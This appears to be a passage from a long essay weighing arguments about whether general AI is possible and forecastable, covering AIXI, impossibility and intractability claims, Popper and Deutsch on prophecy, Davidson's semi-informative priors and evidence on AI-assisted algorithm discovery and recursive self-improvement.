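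AIXI starts without knowing what sort of world it is in. It considers every program *q* that could be producing its observations and rewards, and drops those that disagree with what has happened so far. A program ℓ(*q*) bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ(*q*), so simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. AIXI then takes the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ 2^−ℓ(*q*) × reward(*q*, *a*),

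where the sum covers all the remaining programs. Here reward(*q*, *a*) is the total reward that world *q* would go on to give if the agent did *a* and then followed its best overall plan.

Suppose only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing a red button, while the other is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 3 for pressing a blue one. The shorter program gets four times the weight. Red therefore scores 4 × 1 = 4 and blue scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI presses red.

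Hutter claimed in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI could learn any learnable task. This wouldn't prove that an algorithm for general intelligence exists, because AIXI isn't an algorithm. Running AIXI would require identifying which of infinitely many programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing's work implies that no algorithm can do this for every program. Hutter called AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

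He still thought that AIXI was limit computable, meaning that a computer could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, although nobody could tell when it had settled. Three years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that it is not. They did find a limit-computable version whose expected reward may fall slightly short of the best possible.

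AIXI's optimality is also weaker than it sounds. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth do better than AIXI on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. In a companion paper, Leike and Hutter proved that every way of behaving, including pressing the same button forever, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments.

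Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run, called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs at most *l* bits long that take at most *t* steps per decision. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, it is more intelligent, in a sense Hutter defines, than any other agent within those limits. If some program within the limits were generally intelligent, AIXI*tl* should be as well. But it is disputed whether such a program exists. AIXI*tl* also needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps, and 2^*l* has 302 digits when *l* is 1,000.

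### Marks on what algorithms cannot do

Marks argues that every computer program is an algorithm and that some human traits are not algorithmic, so no computer will ever have those traits. The argument depends on the second premise. To support it, he imagines describing the taste of a lemon to a man born without a sense of taste or smell. No description would give the man the experience. Marks infers that if nobody can write an algorithm explaining the experience, nobody can write software that has it.

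Marks's lemon example shows that a description can't give someone an experience, but not that a computation couldn't produce one, since people who taste lemons don't get the taste from a description either. Marks also lacks the usual kind of proof that something is non-computable. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that an algorithm could tell which programs stop, but Marks derives none from the assumption that a program tastes lemons. It is hard to see how he could, because whether a program stops is a question that an algorithm might answer wrongly, while the taste of a lemon is not an answer to a question.

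Marks's argument about understanding relies on Searle's story of the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room full of file cabinets. When someone passes him a question in Chinese, he finds a card with the same characters and copies out the answer written on it. To people outside, he seems to understand Chinese. Marks says that IBM's Watson, the program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*, is a huge Chinese room.

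A common objection is that the man in the Chinese room is only one part of the system, and a system can do things that none of its parts can. Marks accepts that this is true of lungs, which he describes as dumb cells collectively doing smart things. Similarly, a person can understand Chinese even though no single neuron does.

Marks thinks any creativity in a program comes from its programmer. He imagines small robots on a kitchen floor covered in Skittles. Each robot picks up a Skittle when it bumps into one, and puts it down when it bumps into another. The Skittles end up in piles, and Marks credits the programmer, who knew this would happen.

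Programmers often don't know what their programs will do. Marks describes John Conway's Game of Life, in which four rules decide whether each square on a grid is on or off. People are still finding new patterns in it that Conway could not have had in mind when he chose the rules. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Marks could fairly reply that in the Game of Life it is people who find the patterns, but that wouldn't show that no program could look for interesting patterns.

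Marks rejects emulation on the grounds that only the algorithmic part of a person could be copied. If the non-algorithmic part affects behaviour, some neurons must fire in ways that no computation from their physical causes would predict. Neuroscientists could look for such neurons, but nobody has found any. If the non-algorithmic part doesn't affect behaviour, an emulation could do an attorney's work without it, and Marks would need a different reason for saying that AI will never replace attorneys.

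### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a different case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a computer scientist and philosopher who works at the same university as Smith, sets out their argument in detail. In brief, it runs:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
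2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Emulating the brain requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So general AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems are non-ergodic and non-Markovian. A system is non-ergodic if averaging over space and time loses information about it, and non-Markovian if its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. A conversation is non-Markovian because a remark may refer to something someone said an hour earlier. They add that even an approximate model will fail, because its results diverge exponentially from reality.

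Rapaport replies that the fourth premise could mean either that no *currently known* mathematics can model complex systems (the "Epistemic Cannot") or that no mathematics ever could (the "Logical Cannot"). Landgrebe and Smith need the Logical Cannot, and they compare their result with Turing's proof about programs that stop. But Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the Epistemic Cannot, since they write of "any known type" of model and "any existing form of mathematics". To rule out new mathematics, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, although their descendants invented it.

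Rapaport's reply that someone may invent new mathematics of complex systems is itself an appeal to theories not yet found. No number of failed attempts would refute it. He can fairly use it to rebut a claim of impossibility, because he then needs to show only that nobody has ruled such mathematics out. But it gives no reason to expect such mathematics, and it would be a poor basis for a forecast.

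Rapaport's other reply, which doesn't depend on future discoveries, is that general AI doesn't require a perfect model of a brain. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers don't have it. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Weather models suggest that he is also right about models that drift from what they simulate. A simulation departs from the real weather within a few weeks, but it still produces storms and dry spells much like real ones. Similarly, an artificial person would only have to behave as *some* person might, not exactly as a particular person would.

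Landgrebe and Smith also made a testable claim, that it is impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport remarks in a note that ChatGPT arguably does respond this way, although he doesn't think it understands what it writes. If he is right, engineers have already built something that Landgrebe and Smith argued on mathematical grounds was impossible.

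### An argument that learning is intractable

Some critics accept that a suitable algorithm exists but argue that nobody could find it in a reasonable time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that human thinking is a form of computation. They claim to have proved that learning to imitate it from data is intractable, meaning it is possible in principle but would take an astronomical amount of time or computing power.

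The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. If the proof is sound, it therefore also applies to future algorithms, at least those meant to learn from human behaviour.

Dr. Ingenia samples pairs from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited length that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If *B* is the set of all behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, the program *A* must satisfy

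Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε.

If people in a situation might show any of 10 behaviours out of a possible 1,000, random guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. The program only has to beat this rate by a margin ε, which may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. Dr. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that starts with samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to tell which. Anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could do this by running it on the samples and checking whether the resulting program beats chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems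 that computer scientists believe have none. AI-by-Learning must therefore be NP-hard too.

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes its meaning. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a description of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble anything people do. The proof shows that no fast method can learn *every* distribution of this kind, and Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known something similar since 1984.

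He shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify these images is intractable. But a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that learning to tell which images are darker than average grey is intractable.

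A problem can be hard in general but easy in particular cases. Guerzhoy's example is finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, which is NP-hard in general but easy if each condition mentions only two variables. To show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, van Rooij and colleagues would have to describe it mathematically and prove something about that description. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. The design of the network that learned ImageNet suited images, and another design might suit human behaviour.

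Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by pointing out that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can learn from examples. People usually work through long algorithms on paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning is impossible for an uninteresting reason.

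Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved general AI inevitable. Even a repaired proof would cover only learning from examples of human behaviour, not emulation or programs like those that mastered Go by playing against themselves.

### How many programs there are

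Van Rooij and colleagues are right that an algorithm can exist without anyone being able to find it. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* makes the same point about simple rules of thumb. For example, betting on the more famous competitor is a good rule if famous competitors usually win, but that link between fame and winning doesn't help anyone discover the rule.

A program of 1,000 bits takes up as much space as 125 characters of text, or about twenty words. There are 2^1,000 such programs, or roughly 10^301. If a billion computers had each tested a billion billion programs a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, they would have tested about 4 × 10^44 programs. That would cover every program of up to 147 bits, or about 18 characters, and almost none of the longer ones.

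There might be many suitable programs, yet they could still be a tiny fraction of all programs. If the shortest one has 500 bits, adding 500 bits that do nothing gives 2^500 suitable programs of 1,000 bits. These are only one in 2^500 of all programs of that length, or about one in 10^150.

A neural network with a billion adjustable 16-bit numbers has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, yet engineers routinely find good ones because they don't search at random. When a network is slightly wrong, they can usually work out which numbers to change and in which direction. The size of the space therefore doesn't prove that a search will fail. Success depends on how well partial successes guide the search to better ones, which can't be inferred from a proof that the algorithm exists. Evolution reached general intelligence through partial successes, but it took about four billion years, and nobody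 knows on how many other planets it failed.

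## Whether an unknown discovery can be forecast

Someone who accepts that a suitable algorithm exists may still doubt that anyone can predict its discovery. Popper gave a reason for this doubt in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book about politics. He was attacking people, Marx among them, who thought they had found laws of history and could use them to foretell where society was heading. In the preface he argued:

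1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, as far as it depends on the growth of knowledge.

Few people would deny that knowledge affects history, so Popper's argument depends on whether anyone can predict how knowledge will grow. He thought that predicting a discovery in full amounts to making it. A physicist who worked out in 1900 what Einstein would publish in 1915 would already have had general relativity. Popper applied the same reasoning to calculating machines, arguing that a machine can get its own future results only by doing the calculations, and by then it is too late for a prediction.

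The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel himself.

Popper accepted some predictions about society, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under given conditions. But if general AI needs an algorithm that nobody has yet, its arrival depends on new knowledge, and his argument that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted scientifically seems to apply.

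### Deutsch on prophecy

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing and who admires Popper, extends this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He separates predictions, which follow from good explanations, from prophecies, which claim knowledge that nobody can have yet. He remarks that people in 1900 did not consider nuclear power or the internet unlikely, because they had not conceived of them.

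In a 2012 essay, *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch argued that general AI must be possible, since a computer could in principle emulate a brain. But he thought nobody would build it without a new philosophical theory of how minds create explanations. He found it plausible that only one idea was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. By his distinction, anyone who names a year for general AI is prophesying, because the date depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

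Deutsch also made a forecast when he claimed that AI requires a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including this one. The claim would be false if engineers built general AI without such an understanding. They have since built language models that do a great deal without it, so the claim now depends on those models not being generally intelligent.

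Some of Deutsch's followers reject even probabilistic forecasts of general AI. A poker player can calculate odds because the deck has 52 cards, they argue, whereas science keeps producing possibilities that nobody had listed. This would be a good objection to someone who claimed to have listed every possible discovery, but people can sometimes estimate how often something happens without listing the forms it might take. An insurer, for example, can estimate how often houses catch fire without knowing how each fire will start.

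### Predicting a solution without having it

MacIntyre's Stone Age man could instead have predicted, without inventing anything, that within ten years someone in the valley would find a way for five people to move a stone that then took ten. A wheel or a better sledge would have made the prediction true. Popper's argument doesn't rule out predictions of this kind, because they describe what a discovery will do without specifying what it will be.

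Mathematics provides some data on how often discoveries are made. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites a study by the research group AI Impacts of how long notable conjectures stay open. The study found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. If that rate holds, mathematicians should resolve about six out of a hundred open conjectures in ten years. A forecaster could predict this without knowing any of the proofs, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong. If the conjectures were independent, the chance that none of the hundred were resolved would be only about 0.3 percent.

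The forecast works because it covers a hundred conjectures. It doesn't identify which six mathematicians will resolve, but a forecaster of general AI cares about one particular problem and must therefore decide which group of past problems it belongs to. Conjectures may be a poor choice, since a conjecture is resolved whether mathematicians prove or refute it, but a proof that general AI is impossible would not fulfil a forecast that it will arrive.

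Rates estimated from a few events are even less reliable. The economist Robin Hanson used the timing of earlier upheavals, such as the beginnings of farming and industry, to estimate when the next one will come. Armstrong and colleagues test such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The industrial revolution might have begun with the ancient Greeks, or come much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves. Either change would alter Hanson's pattern, which suggests that the pattern depends a lot on chance. They find it harder to imagine a similar accident breaking Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of components on a chip, as long as technological civilization survived.

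Popper's argument allows forecasts about general AI, but only if the forecaster has evidence for a rate of discovery. Deutsch could still object that a past rate is no guide unless someone can explain why it should continue. That objection is fair, especially when the number of people searching and their tools are changing quickly.

### Steady work and insight

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala distinguished problems that people can solve by "grind", or steady work, from problems that need an insight. When a problem needs only grind, people already know roughly what to do and need time and money. The Human Genome Project, for example, began in 1990 with a fifteen-year schedule and finished in 2003. Its planners could count how much of the genome they had read and adjust their estimates as they went.

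Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs a new insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has been open since 1859. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove it, because they can't measure how close they are to a proof. General AI may be even harder to forecast, because mathematicians at least know what they have to prove, while nobody knows what insight general AI needs, if it needs one. Armstrong and Sotala allowed that a forecast would be easier if any of several insights could lead to AI, though someone would have to give reasons for thinking so.

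A forecast date can mean little when the outcome depends on an insight nobody has had yet. Suppose that each year the missing idea has a 1 percent chance of occurring to someone, given that it has not occurred to anyone before. Statisticians call this chance a hazard rate. Even a forecaster who knew the rate exactly could say only that the idea had an 80 percent chance of taking between about 10 and 230 years. In practice nobody knows the rate, so the range should be wider.

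Forecasters can make it look as if steady work will solve a problem by describing only the part that steady work can solve. Building computers as powerful as a brain takes mostly steady work, so Kurzweil could reasonably extrapolate when it would happen. But his forecast also requires someone to find the software, and the hardware trend can't be used to predict when that will happen. People who think that larger versions of present systems will become generally intelligent are claiming that steady work can now solve the whole problem. If they are right, their dates deserve more trust than forecasts that depend on a new insight.

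### How failure lowers a probability

A forecast that gives a yearly chance can lose support even if no single year refutes it. Suppose one forecaster gives general AI a 10 percent chance of arriving each year and another gives it 1 percent. The probability of ten years passing without general AI is 0.9^10, or 0.349, under the first forecast and 0.99^10, or 0.904, under the second. Ten years without it would therefore favour the second forecast by about 2.6 to 1. This figure is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable two hypotheses make the same evidence. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally credible should then be about 72 percent confident in the second.

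The bare claim that an algorithm exists can lose probability in the same way. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a suitable algorithm exists and thinks that, if it does, researchers have a 10 percent chance of finding it each year. Ten years of failure are certain if there is no such algorithm and have a probability of 0.349 if there is. Their confidence should then fall to

(0.9 × 0.349) / (0.9 × 0.349 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.76.

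Suppose believers are 90 percent confident that an algorithm for general AI can be found and, if it can, expect a 10 percent chance of finding it each year. After a hundred years of failure, their confidence should fall to about 0.02 percent. It would never reach zero, because no failure contradicts the claim. If they had expected only a 1 percent chance each year, ten years of failure would lower their confidence from 90 to 89 percent. If they refuse to give any yearly chance, nobody can tell whether the failures should have surprised them, so they can protect the claim from evidence.

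Forecasters who don't know the yearly chance can learn about it from the failures. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Under these assumptions, his rule of succession gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures and no successes. The result is the same as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before starting to count.

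Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. On the assumption that general AI has not yet arrived, researchers have had 70 years without success, so Laplace's rule gives it a chance of 1/72, or 1.4 percent, in the next year. For the next ten years the chance is

1 − (71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 71/81 ≈ 12.3%.

The middle terms cancel, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. If those ten years also pass without success, the yearly probability of success falls only to 1/82, or 1.2 percent, because under Laplace's rule another decade of failure changes the estimate very little after such a long wait.

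### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In 1956, before the first year of research, Laplace's rule would have given general AI absurdly high chances of arriving, 50 percent within a year and 91 percent within ten years. Davidson points out that people already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The rule's forecast also depends on how time is divided into trials. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91 to 99 percent, although nothing about AI has changed.

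He therefore replaced Laplace's rule with a more general one. In his report, general AI means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that it has not yet succeeded, and he asks what that person should believe. A probability based on so little is a "prior", a starting point that other evidence can change. He calls his priors "semi-informative" because they also use the history of other technologies.

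The rule needs four choices: when to start counting, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and how quickly to lower that chance after failures. If the chance on the first trial is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance on the next one is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*),

where *v* controls how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Someone who starts at 1/100 and then sees 50 failures would drop to 1/600 if *v* were 0.1, to 1/150 if it were 1, and to 1/105 if it were 10. Davidson found the first drop too large and the last too small, and mostly used 1.

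The chance on the first trial matters most. Davidson drew on four comparisons:

- He listed 11 ambitious technologies and scientific advances that took researchers a median of 75 years, and derived estimates between 1/300 and 1/50 a year. He considered this the most informative comparison.
- He supposed that scientists are now trying to build about ten transformative technologies. If each had a high yearly chance, several should arrive every decade, which he did not expect, so he put the chance below 1/100.
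- He assumed that history contains two developments that transformed work and society as much as general AI might, which suggested less than 1/130.
- Mathematical conjectures gave 1/170, but he thought them the least like general AI.

He chose a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, though he called all of these arguments fairly weak. Using 1/300 and a 1956 start, he calculated a 4 percent chance of general AI by the end of 2036, compared with 20 percent under Laplace's rule. After 70 years of failure, the same assumptions give a 2.6 percent chance over the next ten years.

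The choice of starting date changes the forecast only modestly. Davidson also considered starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. This raises the probability of general AI by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 percent if the first-trial chance is 1/300, and from 8.9 to 12 percent if it is 1/100. A forecaster who starts with a low estimate already expects a long wait, so extra years of failure lower the estimate only slightly.

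What counts as a trial makes more difference. Davidson tried calendar years, percentage increases in the total work that researchers had done, and increases in the computation used to develop the largest systems. His estimates for 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
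| An increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The figures based on work and computation are higher because he expected both to grow quickly, which would mean more trials before 2036. He combined the three figures by giving each a weight of 30 percent, with the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that general AI is impossible. He said he set these weights by intuition. The result was 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other choices that he found plausible gave from 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

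Davidson concluded that past failure to build general AI is not strong evidence against it arriving soon. To put the probability of general AI by 2036 much below 5 percent, someone would have to believe that, before research began, there was good reason to expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Objections to the method

Davidson's method doesn't take into account what AI systems can do. He listed this as a weakness and thought it made his estimates for the next few years too high, since the best systems of 2021 fell far short of general AI. By 2026 the same omission might make them too low, because the method leaves out today's language models. Anyone who knows about these models should adjust the estimates, but the method provides no way to work out by how much.

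A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong post explaining the report, also objected that there is no clear "first trial" and that it makes no sense to give one a probability. Each year's research builds on the last. Davidson answered that a forecaster can do without the idea of trials and use the formula to assign probabilities to different amounts of total effort that general AI might need. He also tried models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years but agreed with his rule to within a factor of two after a few decades, because someone in isolation would not know how many steps were left.

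This answer is a better defense of the formula than of the number put into it. If 1/300 has no solid basis, neither do the results. Davidson accepted that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that the estimates were too low. The number of people interested in when AI will arrive keeps growing, the argument goes, so most of them will live shortly before it does. If their number doubles at regular intervals, half of them live within one doubling period of AI's arrival, and a person picked at random from the group should expect it soon. But this assumes that AI will arrive and that interest will keep growing until then. People in 1970 could have reasoned the same way and would have been wrong.

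Davidson's report is consistent with Popper's argument because it doesn't depend on what the missing algorithm is. But this also makes its answer imprecise. A careful forecaster who knows only how much effort has gone into the search, and that it has failed so far, could defend a probability of either 1 percent or 18 percent.

### Machines that search for algorithms

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A newer version of the appeal to future algorithms applies this idea to present AI systems. Its advocates say these systems will help to find better algorithms, which will produce better systems, which will then find whatever is missing. Popper's argument still applies to the content of the discoveries, since he included machines among his predictors. But the claim gives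 a reason to expect the yearly chance of success to rise, a rise that neither Laplace nor Davidson's simplest rule allows.

Machines have already found some new algorithms. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs. A person supplies a program and a way of scoring it. The language models propose changes, the computer scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method published in 1969 requires. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which recovered about 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity, and it shortened the training of Google's language models by about 1 percent.

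The last result is a small example of AI improving AI. But in each case, people chose the problem, and a computer could score the answer within a reasonable time. Nobody has a comparable way to score whether a system handles novelty as people do, and this kind of search can't begin without one.

Other systems change themselves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey on a personal website, lists what each one changes and how the change is checked. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would improve it. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces the proof with a test. It rewrites the program that tells a language model how to work on coding problems, and it keeps an archive of versions and their scores. Its developers reported that it raised its score on one coding benchmark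 from 20 to 50 percent. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from making better use of an existing model.

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether these systems can speed up the training of a language model. It used an open contest to train a small model, NanoGPT, to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 percent speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, though it stressed that the figure was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

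*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI system that improves algorithms to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, which stand for the easy improvements, it clears them quickly and then stops being useful, however fast it works. A better robot reaches higher branches. A burst of discoveries when a new system appears therefore does not show that the discoveries will continue. Someone who forecasts that they will continue needs to show that each new system can find improvements hard enough to help build the next.

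### What the AI companies report

The companies that build these systems report much larger effects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that employees first wrote all their own code, then got short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude models now write 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview of the company's coding agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August.

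These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they discover things. A researcher might spend $600 a day on agents because the agents save time, or because they try many ideas that fail. A company could also write more code without finding better algorithms.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of decisions about what to do next in AI research. In April 2026, the company's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. If independent researchers confirmed this, it would be evidence against the view that machines can only carry out people's ideas.

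### When improvement would feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help with research is enough to cause a self-sustaining acceleration in progress, meaning one that would continue even if the number of human researchers, the computing power and the other outside inputs stopped growing. Even fully automated research could slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last, though I. J. Good assumed that machines able to design better machines would be enough to sustain the acceleration.

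Their test multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. For the return to research, they take the ratio to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. To keep up that pace, research effort must triple each time efficiency triples. For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Past data suggest that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

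Better algorithms would therefore sustain their own progress if those 7 points of capability made AI useful enough to more than triple the research effort. That requires each point to increase the effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. They start from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. The best Claude model later gained 16 points, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. They think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because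 it relies on self-reports.

However, the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, as another estimate they list suggests, while research effort only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9 percent figure is also an average. If the last four points accounted for one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain, they added about 19 percent each.

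In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two coauthors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The bottlenecks could still be serious. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls only from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to the same process can save at most another $0.5 million. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. New algorithms may also need more computing power before they show any benefit, or more data of a kind that machines can't produce.

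The most important possibility for general AI is that only some abilities accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help a system improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI systems might keep improving at tasks that can be scored quickly and automatically, such as speeding up code, while making little progress at learning in unfamiliar surroundings. Research could then speed up enormously without producing the ingredient that critics such as Larson say is missing. Cunningham and colleagues also mention the opposite possibility, that a narrow system working on benchmarks might happen to find a general way of learning.

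### What would count against the claim

If someone says only that AI will eventually find the missing algorithm, no failure can refute that claim either. Calling the process "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI improving AI, doesn't make the claim any clearer. METR explains that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate, or for development without human help. AlphaEvolve is already an example in the weakest sense.

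The claim about self-sustaining acceleration can be tested, but not just by measuring how fast AI improves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the process to an epidemic, with a "reproduction number" that exceeds 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1 if companies keep adding people and chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. The speed of progress in a single year therefore neither establishes nor refutes the claim.

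Researchers would need to separate AI's contribution from other causes of progress. AI companies could help by publishing how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. They could also give randomly chosen teams a more capable model and compare their results with other teams' results. If agents did a hundred times more work but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, that would count strongly against the claim that AI was speeding up its own development. So would a finding that each new model added less to research than the one before, well below whatever threshold the better data implied.

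Confirming an acceleration would not show that it leads to general AI. To test that, an advocate would have to name a task that current programs cannot do before the search begins, such as learning shogi in a hundred games after training on chess. The advocate would also have to give a date by which a method found mainly by AI systems will make the task possible. If the systems had by then produced thousands of faster programs but no such method, the forecast would have failed.

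## Measured algorithmic progress as evidence for future algorithms

People who expect an unknown algorithm to produce general AI often point to how quickly known algorithms have improved. They argue that if progress has been steady for ten years, it will probably continue, and someone will find the algorithms that general AI requires. Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

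### How researchers measure it

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much computation was needed to train a model to match AlexNet, the neural network that learned to classify ImageNet's photographs in 2012. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that they rebuilt 15 models and found that the computation needed had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. A training run that cost $4,400 in 2012 would have cost $100 in 2019 even if computers had not become any cheaper.

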